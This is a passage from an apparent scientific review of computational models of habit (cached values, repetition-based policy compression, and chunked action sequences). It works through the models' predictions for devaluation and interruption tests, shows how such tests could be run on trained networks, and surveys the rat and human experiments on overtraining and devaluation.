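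Unlike Miller and colleagues' equations, Bogacz's model assigns the errors to parts of the brain. It proposes that one population of dopamine-releasing neurons signals reward prediction errors and another signals action prediction errors, which recordings can test. Collingwood lists three signs of an action prediction error: it should peak after an unexpected action, shift to the cues that predict the action as learning goes on, and not depend on reward. Neither original model covers the second sign, because neither describes how an action prediction error develops within a trial.

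### Perseveration as policy compression

Neither model explains why an agent should repeat itself. Looking up a habit strength seems no easier than looking up a cached value, and the cached value is more useful for earning reward. Gershman (2020), in *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity*, proposes that agents repeat themselves because memory is limited and a policy that responds differently to every situation takes more memory to store.

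Gershman measures the complexity of a policy by the mutual information between situations and actions, which is how much knowing the situation tells an observer about what the agent will do. It is zero for an agent that does the same thing everywhere. The policy that earns the most reward within a given limit has the form

π(a|s) ∝ P(a) · e^(βQ(s, a))

where P(a) is how often the agent takes action a across all situations, and β is larger when the agent has more memory to spare. The factor P(a) pulls the agent towards whatever it does most.

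Suppose an agent turns left at 90% of the junctions it meets. At one junction, left leads to worthless juice and right to water worth 0.4. The agent still turns left there with probability 0.80 if β is 2, but only 0.14 if β is 10. It has the correct values in both cases, but with little memory it does better overall by treating most junctions alike.

In Miller and colleagues' model, habit strength belongs to one situation and grows with practice there, whereas Gershman's P(a) is an average over situations. On Gershman's theory, an agent that only ever faced one junction would have nothing to compress and no reason to perseverate. His theory also fixes the size of the effect, since the logarithm of P(a) should enter the choice rule with a coefficient of exactly 1. In data from 91 people learning which response each picture called for, 89% of the estimated coefficients lay between 0.5 and 1.5,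 as did 96% in data from 1,000 players of an online task-switching game. However, Gershman estimated P(a) from each person's last five choices. A running average of recent choices is close to what Miller and colleagues call habit strength, so the good fit does not distinguish the two theories.

### Repetition and reward usually go together

Any repetition account of habit is hard to test because people and animals mostly repeat actions that have been rewarded. In Miller and colleagues' own model, repetition and reward are bound to coincide, since the goal-directed controller steers the agent towards rewarded actions. If an agent has turned left fifty times and received juice each time, we can't tell from its history whether the repetition or the reward built the habit.

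Statistical models of everyday behaviour provide only limited evidence that repetition itself produces habits. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) fitted seven models to the posting times of 2,696 Twitter users, treating Likes as the reward. Models that combined reward learning with a tendency to keep to one's recent posting rate fitted better than models with only one of these processes or with a constant or steadily changing rate. More frequent posters also looked more habitual. But people may keep to a steady rate because of a job or daily routine that the data do not record, so the result is better evidence that posting is repetitive than that repetition itself keeps people posting.

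The repetition account does predict one effect that reward history cannot produce: an action repeated often for little reward should become a stronger habit than one performed rarely for a large reward. To test this, an experimenter must vary frequency separately from value, as the tasks in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* do.

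## Theory: habits as chunked action sequences

In the cached-value and repetition accounts, a habit is tied to one action in one situation. In the third account, an action becomes habitual when practice joins it to the actions before and after it. Melnikoff and colleagues give the example of a regular tea drinker, who decides to make tea and then puts the teabag in the pot, pours in the water and fills the cup without deciding on each step separately.

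Dezfouli and Balleine (2012) turned this idea into a model in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*. They wanted a single explanation of why overtrained rats are insensitive to both devaluation and contingency degradation. In their model, a planner makes every choice and can choose either single actions or ready-made sequences.

When the planner chooses single actions, it works in a closed loop, in which it acts, observes the new situation and chooses again. A chunk runs open-loop, so the previous action determines the next one regardless of what the agent observes. For example, monkeys that had practised a fixed series of three button presses at first kept pressing the usual third button when a different one lit up. The senses can still guide each movement, so a rat in the middle of a chunk adjusts its paw to the lever, but it doesn't reconsider whether to press.

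### When a chunk forms

Committing to two actions in advance saves the time the agent would spend observing and deliberating between them. It costs reward whenever the situation in between calls for a different second action. In the model, an agent in situation s joins action a to a following action a′ if

−C(s, a, a′) < R̄ · τ

On the right, τ is the time saved and R̄ is the average reward the agent earns per unit of time, so their product is what the agent can expect to earn in the time it saves. (Keramati and colleagues, who included Dezfouli, put the same price on planning time.) The left side is the expected loss, which comes from

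C(s, a, a′) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) · (Q(s′, a′) − V(s′))

P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′, and Q(s′, a′) is the value of taking a′ there. Here V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′, not an average over the policy. The difference in brackets is 0 when a′ is the best action and negative otherwise, so −C is the reward the agent expects to lose by taking a′ without first checking which situation it is in.

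Suppose the left lever at the junction fails on one trip in ten, and a light then shows that the agent must pull a chain to get its juice. The agent can make only one response per trip. If it always presses the lever, it loses juice worth 1.0 on a tenth of its trips, so −C is 0.1. In one simulation, Dezfouli and Balleine assumed that a deliberate choice takes 400 milliseconds and the next step of a chunk takes 100, which makes τ 0.3 seconds. If a trip takes 2 seconds, an agent that checks the light earns 0.5 per second, and the time saved by not checking is worth 0.15. This is more than the 0.1 it would lose, so the agent chunks the turn and the press. It then misses the juice on one trip in ten, but its trips take only 1.7 seconds, so it earns 0.53 per second. If a trip took 5 seconds, the time saved would be worth only 0.06, and the agent would do better to keep checking the light.

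Calculating C for every pair of actions at every choice would use up much of the time that chunks save. The model instead keeps a running average of the reward prediction errors that occur when the agent takes the second action after the first. This average is 0 if the second action is always the best one and negative if it often isn't. The cached-value account uses the same error to train the values of actions, but this model uses it to determine whether the agent can safely take the second action without first checking the state that the first action led to.

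The model also explains why habits take long training to form. Dezfouli and Balleine set the initial estimate of C to −2 and its learning rate to 0.001, so that chunks would form only after the agent had learned its environment well. If pressing were always the right response at the left lever, the estimated loss would take about 2,600 trips to fall from 2 to below 0.15.

Once a chunk has formed, the agent stops evaluating the actions inside it, so it computes no prediction errors for them and its estimate of C stops changing. After that, only a fall in the agent's reward rate, R̄, can break up the chunk. To prevent chunks from repeatedly forming and dissolving near the threshold, the model breaks one up only when −C exceeds 1.6 times R̄τ. Since the estimate of C stays at about its value when the chunk formed, R̄ has to fall to about 63% of its value at that time.

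In the model, this explains insensitivity to contingency degradation. If the juice starts to flow as soon as the agent turns left, with no need to press, the agent's reward rate doesn't fall, so it goes on pressing indefinitely. If each press instead delays the juice, pressing lowers the reward rate and the chunk eventually breaks up, but the agent keeps pressing until then.

### A planner that chooses chunks

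Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, illustrate a hierarchical arrangement with someone choosing between a restaurant on their side of the road and one across it. The planner picks the restaurant across the road and starts a chunk: walk to the crossing, look left, cross. When the chunk ends, the planner takes over again and chooses from the menu. In what they call a flat arrangement, such as the model of Daw and colleagues, an arbiter has to decide at every step, including the crossing, whether the planner or the habit system chooses the next action. The hierarchical arrangement needs no arbiter because the planner always chooses what to start.

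According to Balleine and Dezfouli's 2019 review, a situation first prompts an urge towards a single action or a chunk. The urge brings the expected outcome to mind, and the value of that outcome either blocks the urge or lets it through. A single action is evaluated this way each time, but a chunk is evaluated only at its start, so its later steps run without further evaluation.

The surroundings still matter while a chunk runs. The sight of the lever may cue the press, but only if the agent has already started the chunk. If an experimenter put the agent directly in front of the lever, the agent would evaluate the press afresh. This distinguishes a chunk from an ordinary stimulus-response habit, in which the lever would set off the press however the agent got there.

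The planner can also interrupt a chunk, as Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge in the 2013 paper. Whether it succeeds depends on how quickly it detects that the next step is wrong.

### Juice devalued before and after the turn

Suppose the agent at the junction has one chunk for turning left and pressing, and another for turning right and pressing. The juice loses its value away from the junction, before the agent sets off. In the planner's model, the left chunk ends in juice, now worth 0, and the right chunk ends in water, worth 0.4. The agent therefore turns right on the first trip, as an agent without chunks would.

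Suppose the juice is still worth 1.0 when the agent sets off, so the planner starts the left-hand chunk. After the turn, a sign beside the lever shows that the juice has spoiled. An agent that planned every step would go back for the water. This agent presses the lever anyway, because the press comes after 100 milliseconds and the planner would need 400 to replan. The chunk then ends, and on the next trip the planner uses the juice's new value and the agent turns right.

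The agent is therefore sensitive to devaluation when it selects a chunk but not while it carries out that same chunk. Its habit amounts to a single press, whereas the cached-value agent needed nine trips to stop turning left.

### Why overtrained rats keep pressing

The theory has to explain much more than a single mistaken press, because overtrained rats press many times in a test that begins after the pellets have lost their value. If a planner starts each bout of pressing to get a pellet, devaluation should stop the rat before it begins pressing, just as it stopped the agent that learned about the juice before setting off. On this account, simple lever pressing should stay goal-directed however long the training lasts.

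In *Habits as action sequences*, Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) argue that whether a rat keeps pressing after the pellet is devalued depends on where the pellet comes in the sequence. In lever training, the rat presses, goes to the food tray, eats and returns to press again. With only one lever, a press always follows a visit to the tray, so the rat can join these two actions into a chunk. The rat then gets the pellet in the middle of the chunk. The planner values the chunk as a whole, without checking the current value of anything inside it, so devaluing the pellet leaves the chunk's value unchanged and the rat keeps choosing it.

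Dezfouli and colleagues call this a planning mistake, meaning that the rat chooses the wrong chunk because the chunk's value is out of date. They contrast it with a slip of action, in which the agent had good reason to start the chunk but continues after something has made the next step wrong. The agent that pressed for spoiled juice made a slip. It could also make a planning mistake if its trips followed one another without a break and it joined drinking the juice to the next left turn. It would then keep turning left even if the juice had lost its value before the turn.

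In the 2012 simulations of a devaluation test, the simulated rat had not yet formed the chunk after 3,000 choices, and devaluation reduced its pressing at once. After 9,000 choices, it had formed the chunk, and it kept pressing until the lack of food lowered its reward rate enough to break up the chunk. In the 2014 paper, real overtrained rats also became sensitive to devaluation partway through a ten-minute test, although Keramati and colleagues' model predicts this too.

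The position of the pellet also explains why rats with two levers tend to stay goal-directed. If a rat may press either lever after visiting the tray, it cannot join the visit to a fixed next action. The pellet then stays at the end of a sequence, where the planner takes its value into account. Unlike the explanations of Daw and colleagues and Keramati and colleagues, this one does not depend on uncertainty about the levers' values.

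In their 2019 review, Balleine and Dezfouli raise the objection about selection and give the same answer. Devaluing an outcome makes animals perform a chunk less often if the whole chunk earns that outcome, but has no effect if the outcome occurs within the chunk. For the first claim, they cite rats that learned to press two levers in one order for one food and in the reverse order for another. After one food was devalued, the rats performed the sequence that earned it less often, even though the individual presses looked habitual. Balleine and Dezfouli also use this result against the repetition account, since a value-free sequence should not respond to the value of its outcome.

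The second claim has weaker support. The review cites an experiment in which devaluation reduced lever presses less when rats then moved to the food tray than when they did not. Balleine and Dezfouli treat the press and the move as a chunk. But this sequence ends with the pellet, so by their own rule the planner should have lowered the sequence's value. The result fits their account only if the rats had built these actions into a longer sequence that continued past the pellet.

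### What the planner stores about a chunk

This reply explains overtrained pressing but reintroduces something very like a cached value. To keep choosing the chunk, a rat must store how much reward the chunk has brought without using the fact that the reward was pellets. The planner in the 2012 model stores the total reward earned during a chunk as a single number. It also relies on cached, model-free estimates for everything beyond its three-step search.

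Dezfouli and Balleine accept in the 2013 paper that agents may learn the values of chunks in a model-free way, and that their data do not settle whether this happens. They therefore disagree with Daw and colleagues partly about whether the stored value belongs to an action or to a sequence. A more substantial difference is that only the chunk account predicts that the second action depends on having started the first and comes faster as a result.

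Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, identify a further limit. Dezfouli and Balleine had argued that chunks could explain apparent signs of cached values in a task where people make two choices in a row and then either win money or don't. Suppose a person presses left twice, unexpectedly passes through a screen that usually follows a right press, and wins. If the person remembers only that left-left led to a win, planning with chunks favours left-left again, as a cached value would. But if each screen has its own varying number of points, the person has reason to remember which screen led to the reward. Planning then favours a sequence that starts with right, because right usually leads to that screen. Morris and Cushman used payoffs of this kind and still found signs of cached values, which chunks therefore cannot explain.

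It is also hard to predict where a chunk ends. A defender of the theory can therefore explain either result of a devaluation test, by placing the outcome inside a chunk if the rat ignores devaluation and at the end if it responds. The 2013 paper concedes that a person who seems to choose a two-step chunk out of habit might be running a three-step one. It suggests checking whether the third action follows regardless of how the first two turned out.

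Independent signs of chunking would make the theory easier to test. Balleine and Dezfouli propose that a habit should be fast, nearly the same each time, part of a chunked sequence and insensitive to changes in its own outcome. An experimenter can look for the first three signs before devaluing anything, so habit is not defined only by a null result. But skilled movement also shows those three signs, so they cannot establish a habit alone. *Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* reports practised sequences that were automatic, uniform and chunked, but does not call them habits because the experimenters could not test devaluation. Chunk boundaries are much easier to find in a robot policy that outputs a fixed number of movements at a time, because the developer sets that number.

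## Where the predictions of the three accounts differ

The review *Investigating habits* explains that experimenters designed the devaluation test to distinguish goal-directed action from reflex, not one kind of habit from another. Separating the three accounts therefore requires other manipulations. Many of these are easier with a trained network, because an experimenter can copy it, stop its learning, override its actions or replace what it observes.

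The table gives each account's predictions for an agent that has made many trips to the juice. The chunk column assumes a planner that chooses between two chunks, each ending with a drink.

| Manipulation | Cached value | Repetition | Action chunk | Accounts that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice loses its worth before the turn | Turns left | Turns left | Turns right | Cached value and repetition |
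| Juice loses its worth between the turn and the press | Presses; turns left next trip | Presses; turns left next trip | Presses; turns right next trip | All three on the press; cached value and repetition on the next trip |
| Agent drinks worthless juice while it can still learn | Gives up the left turn gradually | Keeps turning left, and the habit strengthens | Gives up the left turn at once | Cached value and chunk, except on speed |
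| Equal value, but left taken more often | No preference | Prefers left | No preference | Cached value and chunk |
| Equal frequency, but left worth more in training; both drinks worthless at test | Prefers left | No preference | No preference | Repetition and chunk |
| After the turn, a light signals that only a chain will bring juice | Pulls the chain | Pulls the chain | Presses the lever | Cached value and repetition |
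| Experimenter looks for expected reward in internal activity | Drives every action | Not needed for the habit | Drives the choice of chunk, but not the steps inside it | Cached value and chunk at the junction; repetition and chunk at the lever |

### Devaluation before and during a trip

If the juice loses its value before the trip, neither the cached value nor the habit strength changes until the agent acts again, so both kinds of agent turn left. The planner looks up the outcome of each chunk and turns right. Okitsu and Sakai ran this test in simulation. They stopped all learning after training and compared the agent's behaviour with and without devaluation, so learning during the test could not explain any difference.

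A left turn doesn't rule out chunking, because the agent may have chunked drinking the juice with its next action. To prevent this, the experimenter can end each training trip with the drink and start the next one in an unpredictable place, so that no fixed action follows the juice.

A right turn doesn't prove that the agent plans, either. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, discusses learners that store predictions of which situations will follow from the present one. Such an agent could store the prediction that turning left leads to juice, multiply it by the juice's current worth and turn right without working through the steps. The experimenter can detect this by swapping the drinks without changing the juice's worth, then starting the agent at the levers so that it discovers the swap there. Back at the junction, a planner turns right for the juice, but the agent with stored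 predictions still turns left because its prediction at the junction is out of date.

If the juice loses its value after the turn, all three accounts predict that the network will still press the lever. The network can be compared with a copy placed directly in front of the lever, with the same sign showing that the juice has spoiled. If the original presses the lever but the copy doesn't, the original's press depended on having started the sequence.

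### Learning from worthless juice

A cached value falls gradually as the agent keeps getting worthless juice. A repetition habit grows stronger with each left turn, so an agent with such a habit can break it only when something else makes the agent turn right. With the settings used earlier for a well-practised agent, its goal-directed controller would take about 30 trips on average to produce the first right turn. The planner switches as soon as it learns that the juice is now worthless.

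The number of trips is an unreliable measure because it depends on the learning rate. The direction of change is more informative, and an experimenter can read it from the network's action probabilities. Each worthless trip should make the left turn slightly less likely if the network learns from reward, and no less likely if it only learns to repeat its past actions.

In an intact animal, the goal-directed system also learns from the bad outcome, which makes it hard to see what the habit system is doing. Balleine and Dezfouli cite experiments in which animals with damage to the goal-directed network kept performing an action that delivered food they would no longer eat. This fits value-free repetition better than cached values, although the damage may also have made it harder for the animals to learn from the bad outcome.

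### Separating frequency from value

The tasks in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* vary the frequency of a person's response independently of its value. An experimenter can do the same with a network simply by overriding the agent's choices during training.

Suppose both drinks are worth 0.5, and the experimenter makes the agent turn left on 450 of 500 trips, in random order. With a learning rate of 0.1, both cached values end up at about 0.50, so a cached-value agent has no preference. Habit strength, which tracks how often the agent takes each action, ends up around 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, so a value-free agent prefers left. This test requires enough right turns for their cached value to level off. After only ten, it would be 0.33, and a cached-value agent would also prefer left.

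In training for the reverse test, the agent turns each way equally often, with juice worth 1.0 and water worth 0.4. A planner would also prefer the juice, so the experimenter makes both drinks worthless before the test. The cached values are still 1.0 and 0.4, so a cached-value agent turns left, toward the juice. A value-free habit agent has no preference because its two habits are about equally strong, and a planner has none because it expects nothing of value on either side.

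Tests must also separate frequency from recency. *The Law of Recency* proposes that people in a familiar situation retrieve their most recent response to it, regardless of what they did most often. After twenty left turns and one right turn, this theory predicts another right turn, whereas habit strength would still be higher for left (0.79) than for right (0.10).

Overriding choices creates a further problem for networks whose training strengthens each action in proportion to the raw reward that followed. Two equally rewarded actions then gain strength according to how often they occur, so the network drifts towards turning left 90% of the time, as if it were copying the experimenter. Subtracting the average reward before each update removes this effect.

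### Interrupting a sequence

In the test with the light, the agent has learned in training that pressing the lever usually works, but that a light sometimes comes on to signal that it should pull the chain instead. Cached values and habit strengths are both specific to a situation, and both are higher for the chain when the light is on, so these two accounts predict that the agent will pull it. In a chunk, the turn determines the press, so the chunking account predicts that the agent will press the lever whether or not the light is on.

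The network must already have learned to respond to the light. A network of any kind might ignore an unfamiliar light and press the lever because everything else looks normal. The experimenter should also place a copy of the network directly in front of the lit lever, to check that it pulls the chain when it hasn't just made the turn.

Dezfouli and Balleine used a similar interruption with people, who made one choice, saw one of two slot machines and then made another choice. A person choosing step by step might also repeat two rewarded choices, so the analysis covers only trials on which the slot machine differs from the one on the previous trial. On those trials, such a person has no particular reason to repeat the second choice. Speed, the other sign of chunking in people, is less useful in networks because many of them do the same amount of computation for every action.

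A network that receives only the current observation and outputs one action at a time cannot form chunks, because one action can't directly trigger the next. To form them, it would need a memory, an input that records its previous action, or an output that covers several actions.

Two tests together separate all three accounts. In one, the agent receives worthless juice during learning, and in the other, the light comes on after the turn. An agent with cached values gives up the juice and pulls the chain when the light is on. An agent with a repetition habit keeps returning for the juice but also pulls the chain. An agent that plans with chunks gives up the juice but presses the lever despite the light.

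### Looking for expected reward inside the network

If a cached value drives the left turn, the network's internal activity at the junction should still encode an expected reward of about 1.0 after devaluation, and artificially lowering that value should make the left turn less likely. A repetition habit doesn't depend on expected reward, so a network that turns left when the only expected reward measurable in its activity is 0 would fit the repetition account better.

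A number in the network that resembles expected reward could be either a cached value or a habit strength, because a well-practised habit also has a strength close to 1. To tell which it is, the experimenter can train the network at two junctions where juice is on the left and water is on the right. The juice is worth 1.0 at one junction and 0.6 at the other, and the water is worth 0.4 at both. After long practice, the agent turns left almost every time at both junctions, so the habit strengths are nearly equal while the cached values still differ.

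A number that tracks this difference may still have no effect on the action, so the experimenter also has to change the number. In a planner with chunks, changing it at the junction should affect which chunk the agent starts, but changing it after the turn should not affect the press.

### How a network learned an action and how it produces it

Some of these tests concern the learning rule that formed a behaviour, and others concern what the finished network computes when it acts. Experimenters have to infer a rat's learning rule from how its behaviour changes, whereas a network's developer wrote the rule. If a test lets the network's weights change, the result mostly shows which rule the experimenter chose. The same network will stop seeking the juice if it is trained further with rewards, and will keep turning left if it is trained further to copy its own actions.

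Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, explain how a learning rule can differ from the computation it produces. Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly to increase reward, and some researchers favour them as models of animal behaviour because they seem to do without values. Fox and Loewenstein reply that these methods still need values for learning, since training has to estimate how much reward each action led to.

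The turn at the junction earns no immediate reward, so a learning rule that used only immediate reward would not teach the agent to favour left. Training has to credit the turn with the juice that follows the press. Many experiments on people use one-step choices, in which immediate reward and value are the same, so the role of value in learning is easy to overlook. Basic policy-gradient methods, however, discard their value estimates after each episode, and the policy doesn't use them to choose actions.

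The cached-value account can therefore be true of a network's training but false of the deployed policy. Reward made the left turn more likely, as the law of effect requires, but the frozen network may contain only a strong tendency to turn left. Fox and Loewenstein treat the whole algorithm, including its updates, as the model of an animal, and a frozen policy is only part of that algorithm. An experimenter studying how the deployed policy works has to use tests that leave the weights unchanged, such as devaluation through the inputs, interruption and changes to internal activity.

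Planned behaviour can also become a habit that no longer requires planning. Miller and colleagues describe a simulation by Karl Friston and others in which an agent doesn't know which arm of a maze holds a reward. It first visits a cue that shows the location, then goes to the correct arm. As it does this, it learns which moves it tends to make. These learned tendencies can eventually produce the behaviour without any beliefs about where the reward is. They include the visit to the cue, so the agent could keep visiting it out of habit and appear to be gathering information.

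### Mixtures

A single network may fit different accounts at different timescales. Suppose an agent runs the turn and the press as a chunk but chooses between chunks by repeating the one it has chosen most often. It will press despite the light and keep returning for worthless juice, a combination that none of the three accounts predicts alone. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* makes the related point that people may learn morning routines through reward, repetition or both.

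Repetition during training may slowly build a lasting tendency into a network's weights, while the record of recent actions in its context quickly produces a temporary one. Clearing the context removes only the temporary tendency.

Reward and repetition may also both change the same stored number, as in the combined model that Pauli and colleagues suggest. In such an agent, receiving worthless juice after a left turn weakens the tendency to turn left, while the turn itself strengthens it. Whether the tendency grows or fades depends on which process is faster.

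Where chunks and cached values coexist, experiments can test whether the cached values belong to single actions or to whole sequences. In an experiment by Morris and Cushman, each first choice led to the same extra screen one time in five. A reward there gives a planner no reason to favour one first choice over the other, but it raises the cached value of whatever the person just did. The person then becomes more likely to repeat only the first action if the value belongs to that action alone, or to repeat both actions together if it belongs to the sequence.

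In Morris and Cushman's first experiment, the average weight on planning was 0.44. This could mean either that people planned on 44% of trials or that they blended planned and cached values on every trial. An experimenter can read a network's action probabilities at each step and check whether they are intermediate throughout or whether the kind of control changes with the situation.

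## Experiments on animals and people

Most experiments on habit test whether practice makes an action insensitive to devaluation of its outcome. All three accounts predict that it can, so the answer can't show which account is right. The question still matters, because the effect has been fairly reliable in rats and very hard to produce in people.

### Overtraining

In 1982, Adams published the classic evidence that long training makes a rat's lever pressing insensitive to devaluation. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) write that many experiments have since found the same in healthy rats. However, *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* cites recent animal experiments with conflicting results.

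For years, only one experiment had shown the same effect in people. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks, each with its own abstract picture. Sixteen trained for one day and fifteen for three. Everyone then ate one snack until it lost its appeal. In the test, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in people through extra training, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students wore electrodes on both wrists and pressed a foot pedal to cancel an unpleasant shock. A white rectangle on the left or right of the screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side. Thirty-six students practised responding to each signal twice, and 38 practised 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist,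 told the students it was safe, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal when that wrist's signal appeared. The students who had practised more did not press more often.

Of the other four attempts, one used a loud noise instead of the shock, one used a reward task in which people learned that some outcomes no longer counted, and two used the task that had worked for Tricomi. Based on the size of Tricomi's effect, eight people per group should usually have been enough to detect it, and all five experiments aimed for at least 24. Thirty-three trials with a signal is little practice compared with a daily routine, so the shock experiment alone is weak evidence about long-established habits, but the two attempts with Tricomi's task are harder to dismiss.

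Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe two later teams that also repeated Tricomi's experiment. Pool and colleagues ran it at several sites, and Gera and colleagues ran it in a brain scanner, as in the original. Both found that pressing for the devalued snack dropped by a similar amount after one day of training and after three.

One explanation is that people do form habits but override them when they have time to think. In experiments that force people to respond very quickly, they make the practised response even when it is no longer correct. The same people respond correctly when they have longer to prepare, and they seem to need about 600 milliseconds. Tricomi's task lets people press at their own pace, so they may be overriding habits that a faster task would reveal.

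### When devaluation fails

In the studies by Pool, Gera and their colleagues, most participants hardly changed their pressing after eating the snack, however long they had trained. Both teams suggested a different explanation, that a single day of training had already made most people's pressing habitual, so further training could add little.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. In their own version, 107 students pressed keys to collect pictures of diamonds and gold bars, worth equal amounts of money. Fifty-five students trained for one day and 52 for three. They then saw a message that one of the two items would now reduce their earnings. Pressing for that item fell sharply in both groups, and the amount of training did not reliably affect the size of the drop.

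The experimenters also sorted participants statistically by how far each had adapted, which put 71 in a sensitive group and 36 in a less sensitive one. Even in the less sensitive group, most people cut back more on the devalued item than on the other. The sensitive group included 77% of the students with three days of training and 56% of those with one day. If one day of training had already produced the strongest possible habit, most people in both training groups should have been insensitive.

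The team then looked at how pleasant each person found the devalued item. People who still rated it fairly highly tended to change their pressing least, with a correlation of 0.32 between the effectiveness of the devaluation and the change in behaviour. The team reanalysed the data from Pool and Gera and found similar correlations, of 0.20 and 0.28. Changes in hunger did not predict changes in pressing in either dataset.

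These analyses were exploratory, and correlations of this size leave most of the differences between people unexplained. The main result may also have arisen because people had a habit but overrode it, since a message about losing money is an unusually clear warning. Still, the ratings show why a group average is a poor check on devaluation. The average can fall because some people's ratings drop sharply, even if the outcome never lost its value for others. Those others will look habitual while pursuing something they want.

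### Planning, cached values and devaluation

If cached values cause devaluation insensitivity, people who learn mainly through cached values should be the least sensitive to devaluation. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* by measuring reliance on cached values and sensitivity to devaluation in the same people.

In their first experiment, 90 people recruited online chose between two pictures. Each picture led to one box 70% of the time and to a different box 30% of the time. Each box's chance of paying out a coin drifted slowly. Suppose someone picks picture A, lands in the box that A rarely leads to, and wins a coin. A planner will tend to switch to picture B next time, because B usually leads to that box. A cached value reflects only that picking A was followed by a reward, so someone relying on it tends to pick A again.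 The experimenters used many such trials to give each person one score for planning and another for value learning.

Each person played two versions of this game, one for gold coins and one for silver, and paid one cent per choice. After 200 trials, they learned that their container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind would earn them nothing. The planning score predicted who would stop paying to play for the worthless coins, but the value-learning score did not. A second experiment with 95 people, which tested preferences between the pictures themselves, had the same result.

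Weak devaluation does not easily explain these findings. After the container filled up, participants in the first experiment had four seconds to grab coins from a display, and they took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones. How selectively a person grabbed coins did not predict whether they kept paying for worthless ones. In the second experiment the relationship was borderline, but planning still predicted sensitivity to devaluation after the analysis controlled for selectivity.

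Gillan and colleagues also fitted a model with a single weight for the balance between the two systems, and people with more weight on planning were more sensitive to devaluation. A defender of the cached-value account can therefore reply that sensitivity depends on this balance. But the separate scores suggest that differences in planning produced the relationship. A person who fails to plan could fall back on cached values, repetition or neither, and would fail the devaluation test in each case.

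### Frequency against value

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* reports the most direct attempt to separate repetition from reward in people. The experimenters trained 220 people over five days and included 213 in the main analyses. In the first task, participants saw two shapes at a time and had 800 milliseconds to choose one. Each shape was worth a fixed number of points between 1 and 9.

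Some shapes were worth the same number of points but were paired with better or worse alternatives. For example, one shape worth 5 points appeared 30 times a day with a shape worth 3 and 10 times with a shape worth 7. For another shape worth 5 points, these numbers were reversed. Participants trying to earn points would therefore choose the first shape about three times as often as the second. They saw the points for both shapes after every choice, so they could learn the value of a shape they rarely chose. The two equal shapes never appeared together during training, so the final test was the first time participants chose between them after learning what each was worth.

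Frequency affected people's choices, but much less than value did. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in past frequency raised the odds of choosing a shape by about 25%, while the same increase in the difference in value raised them almost tenfold. People were also quicker to choose shapes they had chosen often, but they didn't like them any better.

This design does not completely isolate repetition, because the frequently chosen shape was also usually the better of the two on the screen. A person who judged each shape partly against the one shown with it would come to prefer the frequently chosen shape even if repetition had no effect.

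A second task avoided this problem because it had no rewards. A blue frame showed participants which of two figures to select, and in one pair it appeared around the same figure 80% of the time. After 600 training trials with each pair, participants chose freely. They slightly preferred figures they had selected more often, with the odds of choosing a figure rising about 15% for each standard deviation increase in how often they had selected it. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.039), and frequency had no reliable effect on speed or liking.

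The experimenters had also registered a plan to compare models of the choices in the points task. Across the group, a model that learned only values outperformed one that combined value with a count of past choices. At the individual level, the evidence strongly favored value learning alone for 159 people and the combination for 18, and was inconclusive for 36. A later, unregistered comparison added a version of the combined model in which more weight on frequency meant less weight on value, and this version performed best for 211 of the 213 people. The registered comparison is more reliable because its models were chosen before anyone saw the results, but in simulations its method misclassified combined learners as pure value learners about a quarter of the time.

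The same participants completed further habit tasks so the experimenters could check whether different measures agreed. Together, the six tasks covered frequency with and without rewards, two kinds of outcome devaluation, contingency degradation, and reliance on cached values in a two-step game. To save time, each person skipped one of two tasks, and the analysis estimated the missing scores.

The measures barely agreed. The experimenters had set a correlation of 0.5 as the sign of a shared habit process, but the largest correlation was −0.09 between choice measures and 0.20 between measures of speed. None of the tasks predicted people's reports of their everyday habits as strongly as the experimenters had expected. A high score on one task is therefore poor evidence that a person would look habitual on another. This doesn't prove that there are six kinds of habit, because noisy measures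 can produce low correlations even when they share a cause.

### Repetition combined with working memory

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reached a more radical conclusion about learning from reward. She analysed seven datasets totalling 594 people, including children, older adults and people with schizophrenia. Participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture, in sets of two to six pictures.

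With two pictures, people can keep the answers in working memory, which holds a small amount of information for a short time. With six pictures they often can't, so they rely more on a slower kind of learning. Researchers had usually assumed that this slower kind learned cached values.

Collins tested that assumption by looking at mistakes. Every picture had one right key and two wrong ones. Someone who learns from reward should increasingly avoid the wrong key they have tried more often, because it has gone unrewarded more often. With small sets, people did avoid it. With sets of six, people's mistakes showed no clear effect of past failures in four of the five datasets that included sets of that size. In two datasets, people late in learning were more likely to press the wrong key they had already pressed more often.

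Models that combined working memory with cached values could not reproduce this pattern. The best model replaced the cached value with an association much like Miller and colleagues' habit strength. This association between a picture and a key grows every time a person presses that key for that picture, even if the answer is wrong, and does not change when they press a different key. This model fitted best in all six datasets with reliable feedback, and a model of the same type fitted best in the seventh, where 34 people received misleading feedback on some trials.

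Outcomes can still affect this component. In the winning model for the six datasets, the learning rate could be smaller after a wrong answer than after a right one, so success could strengthen an association more than failure did. The model differs from a value learner because failure never weakens an association. Collins also tried adding a cached value as a third component. This didn't improve the fit, but the larger model could still reproduce the mistakes, so cached values might make a small contribution.

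Collins used a simulation to show how an association that grows after every mistake could still help an agent learn the right answer. The agent chose between two options, one rewarded with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. Its working memory held only the last result from each option. On its own, the association component chose at random on average, whatever the value of p. When working memory contributed equally to the choices, the association component learned to favour the better option, and favoured it more strongly the more often that option was rewarded.

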